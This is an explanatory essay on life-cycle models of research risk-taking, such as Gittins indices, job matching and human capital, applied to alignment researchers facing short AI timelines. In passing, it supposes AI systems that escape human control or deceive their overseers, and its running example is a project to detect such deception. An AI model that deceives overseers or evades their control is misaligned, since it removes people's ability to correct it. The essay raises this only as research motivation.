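# When in a Career Scientists Should Take Research Risks: Life-Cycle Models and Short AI Timelines

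## The question and the ideas it rests on

When scientists choose a project, they also choose how much risk to take. Some projects will almost certainly produce a modest result, while others will probably produce nothing but have a small chance of producing something large. Economists, sociologists of science and decision theorists have built models of when in a career a researcher should prefer risky projects, and the models disagree. Some favor risk-taking by newcomers, who have the most to learn about what suits them, have the longest time to use what they learn, and give up less finished work by taking a risk than a productive senior researcher would. Others favor risk-taking by established scientists, because failure can harm someone without a secure job far more than it harms a professor.

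The disagreement has practical consequences in artificial intelligence. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment research as the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm or escaping human control. Some researchers think this work has a deadline, after which human alignment research will stop affecting the outcome because AI systems will be doing the research themselves or will be too powerful to correct. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) gave a shorter timeline, the field's term for such a forecast, with about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

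Suppose two researchers are considering the same alignment project. Tomas finished his PhD a year ago and has a fixed-term post. Ruth has a permanent job, a team and twenty years of productive work behind her. The project would spend two years trying to find a general test, based on a model's internal computations, of whether the model is deceiving the people who oversee it. Suppose also that it has a one-in-twenty chance of working and that success would be worth a hundred ordinary papers. On average, the attempt yields the equivalent of five papers, but nineteen times out of twenty it yields almost nothing.

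If they didn't try, Tomas would write two papers in those two years, and Ruth and her team would write eight. On these figures, only Tomas should try. But Ruth's experience may improve her odds. If she has a one-in-ten chance, her average rises to ten papers and she should try too. The figures also leave out that failure might end Tomas's career, while Ruth would lose two years but keep her job. The models differ in large part over which of these considerations matters most.

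### Spread and expected value

The deception test is a long shot, meaning a project that has a small chance of a large result and will probably produce little or nothing. A safe project has a modest but fairly predictable result. The economists of science Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of a Cochrane review, which pools the existing studies of a medical treatment. A researcher who starts one can be confident of finishing and publishing it.

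Novelty is a poor guide to whether a project is risky. James Allison spent years on one approach to treating cancer through the immune system, at a time when clinicians doubted the whole field and drug companies had lost interest. Franzoni and Stephan argue that persisting with the same approach was the risky course. Allison shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2018. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that many proposals are risky or novel without any real potential for a breakthrough.

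The expected value of a project is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Its spread is how far apart those results lie. Five guaranteed papers and a one-in-twenty chance of a hundred papers have the same expected value but very different spreads. A researcher with only one project left who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer either. Spread becomes valuable when the researcher can see how a project turns out and act on the result.

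In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1979) showed that it can be best to try a riskier option first even when it is worth less on its own. In his example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability one in five and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, quicker, better on average and less variable. The department should still develop omega first, because if omega works it never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails it can still develop alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9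 for starting with alpha.

The gap is small and the numbers are invented, but the reasoning carries over to other cases. A department that can abandon a failed project has no reason to care how badly it failed, so only the upper end of a project's range affects when to try it. Weitzman proved that widening a project's spread while holding its average fixed means it should be tried earlier. His model omits, among other things, aversion to risk, a binding time limit, and options that disappear once the searcher passes them over, as he acknowledged. All of these apply to a scientist with a short contract.

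### Exploring and exploiting

The example is a case of what statisticians and computer scientists call the explore-exploit problem, which they usually explain with slot machines. A gambler knows that one machine pays five tokens on every pull. Next to it is a new machine, of a make in which one in ten machines pays twenty tokens every time and the rest never pay. A single pull is enough to tell which kind it is. The new machine pays two tokens a pull on average, so a gambler with one pull left should stay with the familiar one. A gambler with twenty pulls left should try the new one. Trying it loses three tokens on average, but one time in ten the gambler finds a machine that pays fifteen tokens more on each of the nineteen remaining pulls, an average gain of 28.5 tokens. With three pulls left, the average gain and loss are equal.

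The gambler's horizon is the number of pulls left, and a researcher's is the time left in which a result, or the lesson of a failure, is still useful. A try is one attempt at a new line of research, long enough to show whether it works for the person trying it. The 28.5 tokens are the try's option value, the value it has beyond its own expected output because the gambler can keep playing a good machine and drop a bad one. The Gittins index combines expected output and option value in one score for each line of work, and in the standard version of the problem the best policy is always to pick the line with the highest score.

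The time a researcher has left can change which of two projects to try first. In a puzzle from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a searcher already holds a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, keeping only the best prize found. One box contains 14 with probability one half, the other contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. A searcher who can open only one box should choose the one that may contain 14, which gives an average of 11 after costs, against 10.6 for the other. A searcher who has time for both should start with the one that may contain 18, which gives an average of 11.4 against 11.3. The margin is small in this example, but in other versions of the puzzle, looking only one step ahead loses an arbitrarily large amount.

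For a scientist, a try also has an opportunity cost, which is the work they would otherwise have produced in that time. It was two papers for Tomas and eight for Ruth. Franzoni and Stephan liken it to the price of a lottery ticket, which the buyer pays whatever the draw, and they keep it separate from any loss from the outcome itself. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that as AI makes technical execution easier, the returns to senior alignment researchers with good judgment about direction rise sharply. If that is right, Ruth gives up more by spending two years on a failed project than she once did, although the same judgment might also help her pick a better risky project.

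Recovery is a researcher's ability to regain position and output after a failed project. In the alpha and omega example recovery is perfect, since alpha is still available and unchanged after the department tries omega. Recovery isn't guaranteed in an academic career. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours generally recommends long shots, arguing that a success can last for decades and a failure takes up a few years at most. But its guide, *Career exploration*, limits this advice to people with a backup plan, and describes academia as hard to re-enter for people who leave after the PhD. A newcomer who takes on a risky project and has nothing to show for it when the contract ends may be in much the same position as someone who left.

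### Three meanings of "young"

The common advice to take risks while young combines three conditions that often occur together but affect the choice differently: little experience, many years left in a career, and an insecure job. Scientists with little experience know less about which lines of work will suit them, so they learn more from each attempt, and they usually give up less output while trying. Those with many years left can use a discovery for longer. Both conditions favor risky projects. An insecure job favors safe ones, because it makes recovering from a failure harder.

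80,000 Hours gives three reasons to explore early in a career: you have the most time to benefit, you know the least about what is best, and switching is easiest. Only the time left necessarily depends on age. The guide makes an exception for a middle-aged person who has just quit a long corporate career, who may do well to explore again despite having fewer years to use the result. Experience may also not carry over to a new field. Franzoni and Stephan quote an eminent scientist who changed fields at 55. He feared the personal consequences of going from leader in one field to unknown in another, with trouble getting money and collaborators, but had never worried about finding nothing. He reported that the problems he feared lasted for years.

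Job security does not follow age closely either. Many American researchers hold what Franzoni and Veugelers call "soft money" positions, in which they must win grants to pay their own salaries, and they can stay in these positions for a long time. Franzoni and Veugelers also report a study of applicants to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of frontier research. Applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win grants, and the penalty was larger for those early in their careers. Early-career applicants at top host institutions escaped it. Those applicants were inexperienced too, so the penalty is hard to explain by inexperience alone, which suggests that the backing of a trusted institution made the difference.

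Career stage is therefore better measured by years of research experience and job security than by date of birth. The models differ on which condition drives the result. In job matching models, the main factors are inexperience and the years left to use what one learns from an attempt. In human capital models, which treat skill as an investment, the main factor is the value of an experienced researcher's time. In models of scientific rewards, it is the effect of failure on someone whose job is at stake. A deadline changes only the years left. If human alignment research stops mattering in five years, Tomas and Ruth have the same five years in which to affect the outcome. Tomas loses the advantage of a longer horizon, but he is still inexperienced and his post is still temporary.

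### Private and social payoff

Tomas may expect his career to outlast the deadline and plan accordingly. The private payoff of a project is what it brings the scientist's career, and the social payoff is what it brings the field or the world. Franzoni and Stephan observe that the two have different lower limits. At worst, a failed project is usually worth nothing to science and society, apart from the time and money it used, but the scientist can lose reputation, position or future funding. A long shot can therefore be a good bet for the world but a bad one for the scientist. For the same reason, a model of what scientists will do, given the rewards they face, is different from a model of what they should do.

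Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model the individual scientist's choice as a race to solve one important problem. Each scientist has some amount of scientific capital (ability, money, staff and contacts). Doubling her capital doubles both the rate at which she is likely to solve the problem and the value of the ordinary work she gives up for each month in the race. Every entrant pays the same fixed startup cost, and only the first to solve the problem wins the prize.

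In their example, three scholars are deciding whether to try to decipher a newly found ancient script. The renowned scholar has capital of 10, her mid-career colleague 5 and an early-career researcher 4. The prize is 20 and the fixed cost is 4. The renowned scholar enters regardless of what the others do. If the mid-career scholar enters too, the early-career researcher would lose about 0.8 on average by joining, so she stays out. The fixed cost deters her because it is the same for everyone, which makes it hardest to recover for the person least likely to win. Opportunity cost does not deter the renowned scholar, because her chance of winning has grown in proportion to the value of her other work. It would deter Ruth more than Tomas only if twenty years had raised her ordinary output by a larger factor than her chances on the new project.

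Society benefits from an earlier solution, whoever wins the prize. By Bergstrom and colleagues' formulas, the early-career researcher's entry would cut the expected time to a solution by about a fifth. The total amount of ordinary work set aside would not increase, because more people would be working for a shorter time, so the only extra cost to society would be her fixed cost of 4. Whether the earlier solution justifies that cost depends on how urgently people need it, which she does not consider in her own calculation. This question matters more as the deadline in alignment research gets nearer.

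## A job-matching model in which newcomers try risky work first

People cannot know how well a job suits them until they have done it for a while, and a bad match does limited harm if they can leave. The labor economics paper *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (Miller 1984) uses this idea to calculate which jobs a worker should try first. The same mathematics fits a scientist choosing among lines of research, with research output in place of wages. In this model, a newcomer should often begin with the line she knows least about, even when she expects it to yield less than the alternatives.

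### Fit, luck and the index

Miller treats the return from a job as the sum of fit and luck. For a single line of research, the return from one try is

x = θ + σε

Here x is the output of the try, for example the number of papers in two years. Fit is θ (theta), the output the scientist would average if she stayed in this line forever. Luck is ε (epsilon), drawn at random for each try from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The size of luck's effect is σ (sigma), which economists call noise. The model leaves out anything that raises output by the same amount in every line, because it cannot affect the choice between them.

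The scientist sees x but never θ or ε, so she cannot tell from one poor result whether the line suits her badly or she was unlucky. Before her first try she has only a belief about θ, which Miller represents as a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the output she expects, and there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true fit lies within s of m. The standard deviation is small for a line close to her doctoral work and large for one in a field she has only read about.

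Each try changes the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. After n tries with an average result of x̄,

new m = (m/s² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²)

new s = 1 / √(1/s² + n/σ²)

The new mean is a weighted average of what she expected and what she observed. Evidence gets more weight when there is more of it, when it is less noisy, or when she was less sure to begin with. Suppose she expects three papers per try, with a spread of three and noise of three, and her first try yields seven. Her expectation and the evidence have equal weight, so she now expects five papers, and her spread has fallen from 3 to about 2.1. The spread would have fallen by the same amount if the try had yielded nothing.

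A scientist who always worked on the line with the highest m would never learn that a less promising line suited her better. Miller's workers instead choose the line with the highest Gittins index. Scully and Terenin explain the index by comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In their puzzle, opening a box costs 1, and a box's index is the prize already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For the box that holds 18 with probability one fifth, the index is 13, because a one-fifth chance of gaining 5 is worth exactly 1. For the box that holds 14 with probability one half, it is 12. The box with the higher index is the right one to open first, and the index identifies it without comparing sequences.

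The index of a line of research is the level of steady, known output at which the scientist would be indifferent between taking that output forever and trying the new line first, with the freedom to fall back on the known output. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) equivalently describes the index as the price per try that a rational learner would pay to work on a line until she chooses to stop. Gittins and Jones, who proved that following the index is optimal, called it the dynamic allocation index, as Miller does. According to *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017), most people now call it the Gittins index.

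With normal beliefs the index has a simple form:

index = m + s × D

The first term is the expected return and the second is the option value of trying the line. D is the number of spreads by which the index exceeds the expected output. It depends only on the noise relative to the spread and on the discount factor b, the weight the scientist puts on output one try from now relative to output today. If b is 0.9, a paper from the next try counts nine tenths as much as a paper from this one.

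### When one try reveals everything

D usually has to come from a computer, but it has a formula when there is no noise, so that a single try reveals θ exactly. Suppose the scientist's present line yields a known K per try. If she stays in it forever, the discounted total is K/(1 − b). If she tries the new line, she expects m from the first try. From then on she keeps whichever line is better, so her output in each later try is the larger of θ and K. She is indifferent when

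K/(1 − b) = m + b × E[max(θ, K)] / (1 − b)

where E means the average over her belief about θ. The K that solves this equation is the index.

To find D, measure everything in spreads from the mean. Write θ as m + s·z, where z is a standard normal variable, and K as m + s·D. The m's and s's cancel, leaving

D = b × E[max(z, D)]

The average on the right has two parts. With probability F(D) the draw z falls below D and she returns to her old line, which contributes D × F(D). When z lies above D she keeps the new line, and those cases contribute f(D). Here f is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and F is the area under the curve to the left of that point, known as the normal density and distribution. Substituting and collecting the terms in D gives

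D = b f(D) / (1 − b F(D))

D appears on both sides, so one finds it by trial and error, and there is only one solution for each b.

The same formula works for a career that ends. Suppose the scientist has time for N tries, including this one, and values output equally whenever it comes. If she stays, she produces N × K. If she tries the new line, she expects m once and then the larger of θ and K for the remaining N − 1 tries. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives the earlier equation with (N − 1)/N in place of b. A scientist with fifteen tries left therefore has the same D as one whose career never ends but who values each try at 14/15 of the one before. If a try takes two years, that is a discount of about 3.4 percent a year, and with five tries left the equivalent discount is more than 10 percent a year.

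If each try takes two years, a scientist with 30 years left has fifteen tries, so b is 14/15 and D is about 1.05. With 10 years left she has five tries, so b is 4/5 and D is about 0.64. D is measured in spreads, so multiplying it by s converts it to papers. Suppose she can count on six papers every two years from her present line, and her belief about a new line has a spread of three papers. With 30 years left she should give up at most about 3.2 papers in the first try, so the new line is worth trying if she expects at least 2.8 papers from it. With 10 years left she should give up at most 1.9, so she needs to expect about 4.1.

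| Years left | Two-year tries left | D | Papers worth giving up in the first try (spread of 3) | Chance the new line proves better, if she gives up that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 12% |
| 30 | 15 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 15% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.90 | 2.7 | 18% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 26% |

The second row can be checked by hand. A new line expected to yield 2.8 papers has about a one-in-seven chance of beating the six she produces now. When it does, it yields about 1.5 more papers per try on average, or roughly 22 more over the remaining fourteen tries. One seventh of 22 is about 3.2, the number of papers she gives up in the first try. The expected gain therefore makes up for the loss, even though the attempt fails six times out of seven. A scientist with less time left needs better odds because a success has fewer tries in which to make up the loss.

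Cutting the years left from 30 to 10 reduces the worthwhile sacrifice by only about 40 percent, and going from 30 years to 40 raises it by only a tenth. Lattimore proved more generally that as the number of remaining tries grows, the gap between the index and the expected return grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The large drops in D come near the end, and D is zero with one try left because nothing the scientist learns can change what she does afterwards.

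These figures are illustrative because they assume a two-year try, a spread of three papers and a perfectly informative result. Doubling the spread would double every sacrifice in the table. The formula is exact only for a choice between one uncertain line and a line with a known yield. Lattimore shows that picking the line with the highest index can be slightly wrong when several lines are uncertain and the career has a fixed end. The rule is optimal in general only when the future is discounted at a constant rate forever.

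In practice, an index rule is still a good approximation to the optimal policy. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) defines an index that depends on current beliefs and the time remaining. Its simulations, which compare this index with the true optimum for two options over up to 70 rounds, support using it. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs* uses a simpler method, choosing a discount factor to suit a clinical trial of fixed length. In most of its simulated trials, this did almost exactly as well as an index designed for a fixed horizon.

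### Ignorance, noise and patience

Miller's main findings describe how the index changes with how much the worker already knows, how noisy the results are, and how much she cares about the future.

Prior knowledge about a line lowers its index, so of two lines with the same expected output, a scientist should first try the one she is less sure about, as in Weitzman's search problem. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that, for normally distributed returns, the index never falls when the spread of the prior belief rises. A line with a lower expected output can even have the higher index. Suppose a scientist expects five papers per try from one line, with a spread of one, and three from another, with a spread of three. If her b is 14/15, the indices are about 6.1 and 6.2, so she should begin with the second line.

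Patience raises the index, most of all for uncertain lines. If the same scientist has b of 4/5, the two indices become about 5.6 and 4.9, and she should begin with the safer line. Her beliefs about the two lines are unchanged, but she gives less weight to the years in which she would benefit from a discovery.

Noise lowers the index because the scientist learns less about her fit from each try. Suppose the noise is as large as the spread, as in the example where a result of seven moved the expectation from three to five. If she decides after a single try whether to stay, the largest sacrifice worth making falls from 1.05 spreads to about 0.74 for b of 14/15, and from 0.64 to 0.45 for b of 4/5. She can do somewhat better by continuing until the evidence is clearer, but never as well as she could without noise. Great uncertainty about fit therefore justifies a risky start only if the work will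 reveal the fit reasonably soon. These two conditions often don't occur together. The most speculative lines of research may be both the ones a newcomer knows least about and the ones whose results are hardest to interpret.

In the typical career these results imply, a newcomer begins with the line that has the highest index, often a risky one. If her results are poor, m falls, and since s has also fallen, the index drops below that of another line and she moves. If her results are good, m rises and she stays. As she gains experience in a line, its spread shrinks toward zero and its index approaches its expected output.

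The formula can also be used to estimate how long this takes. Suppose a scientist has an endless supply of new lines that look equally promising, b is 14/15, and one two-year try settles the question of fit. She should keep moving until she finds a line whose fit is at least 1.05 spreads above the average. About one line in seven clears that bar, so on average she would try seven lines over about fourteen years. With b of 4/5, she would try about four. Few scientists have the means to abandon six lines in a row, so these numbers are better read as a sign of how much exploration the theory favors when there is no penalty for it.

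### Experience is not the same as years left

Workers in Miller's model discount the future at a constant rate and expect to work forever, so a sixty-year-old has as much future ahead as a twenty-five-year-old. Young workers try risky jobs because they are inexperienced. An older worker who moves into an occupation she has never tried has the same spread and the same D as a beginner with the same beliefs, and should be just as willing to take a loss to learn.

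Older workers in the model still experiment less, for two reasons. They have usually found something that suits them, so a new line of work must beat a higher K. They have also already tried most of the risky options and kept only the ones that worked. Neither reason applies to an established scientist whose field has just stopped producing results, or to one moving into a new field. By Miller's reasoning, such a scientist should try risky work as readily as a doctoral student.

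The fall in D from 1.05 to 0.64 is a separate effect, caused by adding an end date. An AI deadline would lower D in the same way for both newcomers and veterans.

### Experimentation that starts small

In Miller's model, workers learn from each job at a fixed rate. The economists Kate Antonovics and Limor Golan let workers choose how much to learn by choosing jobs that reveal more or less about their skills. Workers often give up current output to learn more, since the job that reveals most is often not the one at which they are currently most productive. In their 2006 working paper, *Experimentation and Job Choice*, Antonovics and Golan found that experimentation is most valuable when workers are young and inexperienced, but that the optimal amount is very small at first, rises with experience and eventually declines.

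This seems to conflict with the idea that newcomers should experiment most. One possible explanation is that a little information can be worth nothing. Information is useful only if it might change a decision, and a weak signal rarely changes the mind of someone whose best guess clearly favors one option. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz first described this problem, and Antonovics and Golan cite a paper on it by the economists Hector Chade and Edward Schlee.

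Suppose the scientist who gets six papers per try expects four from a new line, with a spread of three and noise of three, and has 30 years left. Spending a full two years on it is worthwhile, because she gives up two papers for a chance of finding a better line that is worth about 2.8 papers over the rest of her career. Spending only a tenth of her time on it is not worthwhile, because she gives up 0.2 papers for information worth about 0.06. The result is so noisy that it will almost never persuade her to switch.

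Now suppose that the new line looks worse to her, so that even a full try isn't worthwhile. Her best course is to experiment very little. But she will still learn something about her abilities from her ordinary work, without giving anything up. For some people, a few good results will raise their expectations for the harder work until a full try is worthwhile. The average amount of experimentation then rises for some years. It falls later, when people know their skills and have fewer years to use what they learn. This fits the rise and fall that Antonovics and Golan describe, although they may have had other reasons for the low starting point, such as how much a beginner learns in any job.

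If the pattern holds for science, the best time for a risky project is some way into a career, after a researcher has learned enough from safer work to know which risks are worth taking. A doctoral student would gain the most from perfect knowledge of where her talents lie, but she may have no practical way to get it. The model would also imply that a full two-year commitment to one uncertain line of research can be better than a small side project in the same area, which takes less time but teaches too little to act on.

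The empirical support is indirect. In the published article of the same name, Antonovics and Golan (2012) combined an American dictionary of occupations with a survey that has followed a group of young people since 1979 to build an index of how much each occupation reveals about a worker's skills. The patterns of job choice and wage growth were consistent with workers accepting lower wages to learn what they are good at. The study is weaker evidence about exactly when in a career they should do so, and none of its evidence comes from scientists choosing projects.

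### How well the model fits research

Miller's use of the Gittins index requires that workers learn nothing about one job by doing another. Research rarely meets this condition. A chemist who fails at one hard problem learns something about her ability to solve the next one, and about whether she likes hard problems. In *Job Design, Job Assignment and Learning in Organizations*, an earlier version of their work from 2004, Golan and Antonovics argue that the standard Gittins solution does not apply when abilities are related in this way, and solve their model numerically.

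They also found that good workers can become permanently trapped in bad jobs through bad luck. A good worker who happens to perform poorly may move to a job that depends little on talent. Her performance there reveals little about her ability, so nobody discovers the mistake. Golan and Antonovics tested the model on twenty years of personnel records from one firm and found tentative support for it.

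Suppose a scientist's fit with two new lines has a correlation of one half, and a clean try of line A puts her one spread below what she expected. She should then expect half a spread less from line B and be a little less uncertain about it. With b of 14/15, the most she should give up to try line B, measured against what she originally expected from it, falls from 1.05 spreads to about 0.41. If the lines were unrelated, this limit would not change. One failure can therefore end a newcomer's exploration even when she follows the best policy, and if the failure was partly bad luck, she stops partly because of chance.

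The same connection can also make a first try more valuable, because the try teaches a researcher about several lines at once. In a study of computer scientists in industry, the economist Wu (2024) similarly assumes that nobody, including the recruit, knows a new recruit's research ability, and that firms learn about it only from performance in innovative work, not from routine tasks. If so, safe work teaches a researcher little about whether she could do risky work, which strengthens the case for trying risky work early. It also weakens the earlier explanation for starting small, which relied on learning from ordinary work. Wu estimates that better information for employers would, partly by letting firms place new recruits more efficiently, raise the total innovative output of computer scientists by about 5 percent, which is a worthwhile but modest gain.

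Gittins indices can still work when occupations are related. de Melo and Papageorgiou (2024) showed this in *Occupational Choice, Human Capital and Learning*, using a model in which skills and information both carry over partly from one occupation to the next. In the model, and in data they examined, the workers most likely to switch are those with little time in their occupation and those with low pay. This matches Miller's picture of a newcomer who moves on when a match disappoints, so that picture does not depend on jobs being strictly unrelated.

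Miller also assumes that fit never changes. A line of research that suits someone can still run out of good problems, become crowded, or lose its importance when another group solves the main question. Suppose that a good new line stays good for four more tries after the first and then falls back to the yield of the scientist's old line. The most she should give up to try it is 0.64 spreads, even if she has 30 years left. The limit is the same for a colleague with 10 years left, who has time for only four more tries. In a field where discoveries go stale within about eight years, having decades ahead gives a newcomer no advantage in choosing among lines, though she may still be more uncertain about them.

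Fast-moving fields also keep producing new lines of research, so experienced researchers continue to face options they know as little about as beginners do. Together, the two changes narrow the difference between career stages, because newcomers have less of an advantage in time to use what they learn, and veterans again have more to learn from trying untested work.

Few projects reveal fit in one try, and a try may take longer than two years. If it takes five, a scientist with 30 years left has six tries, and her D is about 0.71. A veteran with 10 years left has two, and her D is about 0.28. The veteran loses proportionally more because one five-year try uses up half her remaining time. Slow and ambiguous feedback therefore makes exploring less valuable for everyone and widens the gap between people with long and short horizons.

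A bell curve describes a long shot poorly because it makes a very bad surprise as likely as a very good one. The slot machine with a one-in-ten chance of paying twenty tokens, and otherwise nothing, is closer to what scientists mean by a long shot. It pays two tokens per pull on average, with a spread of six. A normal belief with that mean and spread would have an index of 8.3 with fifteen pulls left and 5.8 with five, while the slot machine's actual index is 12.5 and 7.1. The normal version therefore understates the value of trying a long shot, especially for someone with more time left.

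Those figures assume, however, that the machine keeps paying twenty tokens every time. Some scientific successes resemble this, such as a new method that leads to a stream of papers or a new field with many problems in it, but others bring only a single reward. The test for deception that Tomas and Ruth are considering would be worth a hundred papers if it worked, but researchers would need to discover it only once. If nothing follows from it, a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth five papers whether the researcher has 30 years left or four, provided there is time to finish and use the result. The Gittins index gives newcomers a much larger advantage on projects that would open up a line of work they could continue than on projects with a single reward.

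Miller's model assumes that a worker who tries a new job and fails can return to her previous one on the same terms. This is the hardest assumption to carry over to science, and models of scientific rewards that include a penalty for failure often reverse the advice that newcomers should try risky work first.

Miller's comparison of Tomas and Ruth would also depend on why she produces more. If they hold the same beliefs about a line that neither has tried, they should give it the same index, and she is less likely to try it only because her present line yields eight papers to his two. That reasoning holds if her eight papers come from a good match with her present field. If they come from skill and a team that she could take with her, the new line's expected yield and spread, as well as the fallback, could all be four times as large for her as for Tomas, and the two should then make the same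 choice.

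## Human capital models and the cost of a senior researcher's time

Ruth writes four papers in the time Tomas takes to write one. In the job-matching model, she is faster because she has found work that suits her, whereas in human capital theory she is faster because of the skill she has built over twenty years. Economists who use the theory, following Gary Becker's work of the early 1960s, treat skill as a stock that people add to by investing time. It wears away if they stop investing, and it yields a return for as long as they keep working.

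Human capital models can be used to value the two years a researcher would spend on a long shot, and the value of that time rises with experience. The odds of success may also rise with experience, but the standard models don't include them.

### Skill as an investment

Suppose Tomas and Ruth each spend a month learning a new statistical method. Tomas, who writes one paper a year, gives up a twelfth of a paper, and Ruth, who writes four, gives up a third of one. If the method adds 0.02 papers a year to each researcher's output, Tomas makes up the loss in just over four years and Ruth in nearly seventeen. If Ruth has ten years left before retirement, learning the method would reduce the total number of papers she writes.

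That gap depends on the method adding the same number of papers for both researchers. If it instead raises each researcher's output by 2 percent, Ruth gains 0.08 papers a year and recovers her cost as quickly as Tomas does, because the experience that makes her time more expensive also makes it more productive.

The number of years left in a career matters in either case. Learning the method breaks even after four years only if the skill lasts. If the skill fades by 20 percent a year, breaking even takes about nine years, and anyone closer to retirement than that loses by learning the method. Life-cycle models therefore usually imply that people should invest in skills early, and that their output will rise, peak and then decline. Studies of scientists generally fit this pattern, according to Diamond's *Economics of Science* (2008), although the age at the peak varies widely by field.

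### Two reasons to do research

Levin and Stephan (1991), in *Research Productivity over the Life Cycle*, applied this reasoning to scientists and tested it. Thursby, Thursby and Gupta-Mukherjee (2005), in *Are There Real Effects of Licensing on Academic Research?*, describe how their model works. A scientist divides her working time between research and teaching, and her salary depends on how much she is teaching and how many publications she has accumulated. Moving an hour from teaching to research therefore lowers her pay now and raises it in every later year.

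If money were a scientist's only motive, she would do less research as retirement approached, because she would have fewer years in which to collect the higher salary. But she also enjoys solving puzzles, and that pleasure is the same at 64 as at 34. Her research output therefore declines over her career, but less so if she has a strong taste for research.

Levin and Stephan combined a repeated survey of American PhD holders with an index of scientific publications, covering six subfields of physics and earth science from 1973 to 1979. The repeated survey let them follow individuals as they aged instead of comparing old scientists with young ones. They found the expected aging effects in every subfield except particle physics, where they noted that scientists often speak of being on a "religious quest." They took this as a sign that particle physicists were not doing research as an investment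 in future earnings.

A single exception is weak evidence for that explanation. Particle physicists often publish in large collaborations, so a count of papers might not reveal one member's declining effort. Levin and Stephan also expected the most recently educated scientists to be the most productive because they had learned the newest methods, but the data did not generally support this. Any advantage that recent training gives newcomers on risky projects did not generally show up in their ordinary output.

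The estimates also depend on how one separates the effects of age, generation and calendar year. Because a scientist's age is the current year minus her year of birth, no data set can separate the three without an added assumption. In *Identifying Age, Cohort and Period Effects in Scientific Research Productivity*, Hall, Mairesse and Turner (2005) found that productivity appeared to peak in the forties even in artificial publication records where age had no effect. Among real French physicists, the estimated peak moved between about 38 and 50 depending on which birth year they left out as the reference. Levin and Stephan grouped generations together, which is a reasonable solution, but their estimates of aging effects are only as reliable as that grouping.

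In this model, scientists do less research as they age because it pays them less, not because they lose ability. Their falling output is therefore no evidence that they would do a given project worse. This matters for long shots because a funder can change incentives but can't restore lost ability.

### A threshold at the start of a career

A more recent model, from Feichtinger, Grass and Kort (2019), in *Optimal scientific production over the life cycle*, adds a second stock, reputation. A scientist's rate of publication is

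P = K^α × (R + 1)^β

where K is knowledge and R is reputation. Reputation raises output because it helps a scientist find better coauthors and learn which journals to approach. In their examples α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so doubling a scientist's knowledge raises her output by about 74 percent, and a reputation of 3 gives her twice the output she would have with none. Someone with no knowledge publishes nothing, however well known she is.

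At each moment she chooses how much effort to put into learning, I, and how much into networking, N. The stocks then change according to

change in K = g(K) × I − 0.2K

change in R = h(K) × N − 0.1R

Each year, the researcher in the model forgets a fifth of her knowledge and loses a tenth of her reputation. The functions g and h measure how much each unit of effort achieves. Both rise with knowledge, K, so people who know more learn faster and make a better impression when they present their work. In one example, a unit of learning effort adds 0.2 to knowledge when K is 0.5 and more than 0.4 when K is 2.

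Her aim is to make the following total as large as possible over a career of T years:

the discounted sum of [P − C₁(I) − C₂(N)], plus the discounted value of κ₁K(T) + κ₂R(T)

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of effort. They are negative for small amounts of effort, because moderate research and networking are enjoyable, and grow quickly when she works too hard. The last part is the value she places on her knowledge and reputation when she retires, with κ₁ (kappa) as the weight on knowledge and κ₂ as the weight on reputation.

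The system has no closed-form solution, so Feichtinger and colleagues solved it numerically. In one example, a scientist has a 50-year career ahead and places no value on her final knowledge or reputation. If her initial knowledge is above 0.5, her best plan is to invest heavily, and her output rises for years before declining toward retirement, a pattern they call typical. If she starts below 0.5, her best plan is to let her research decline from the beginning, which they call fading.

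The threshold exists because effort yields more for people who already know a lot. At K = 0.5 and no reputation, the effort needed just to replace what she forgets lowers her payoff by about 0.65 a year by the model's formulas, while her papers add about 0.57. Staying at that level is therefore a poor plan. She can work up to a level where learning is easier and reputation multiplies her output, or she can make less effort and let her knowledge decline. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent between the two, although the first yields far more papers. The model describes what is best for the scientist, and her best choice can be a large loss for her field.

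A scientist who doesn't care what knowledge or reputation she will have at the end of her career winds down as retirement approaches. If she values both, she works harder in her last years. In that case, her output rises throughout her career if she starts above the threshold, and otherwise slumps in the middle before recovering.

A shorter career usually weakens the reason to invest, but it can strengthen it if scientists care strongly about their reputation at retirement. In a version of the model with this assumption, the knowledge needed to make an active career worthwhile is about 0.42 if the career never ends and 0.26 if it lasts 50 years. If it lasts less than about 30 years, the threshold disappears and everyone should invest. This happens because the reward for a good reputation comes at the end of the career, and a shorter career brings it closer.

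### Risk and unequal careers

Neither model includes project risk. Effort always brings the expected return, so researchers never fail or have to recover from failure. Thursby and colleagues, who extended Levin and Stephan's model to include income from licensing inventions, state that their version has no uncertainty either. These models still describe how much ordinary output a researcher would give up at each stage of her career by taking on a risky project.

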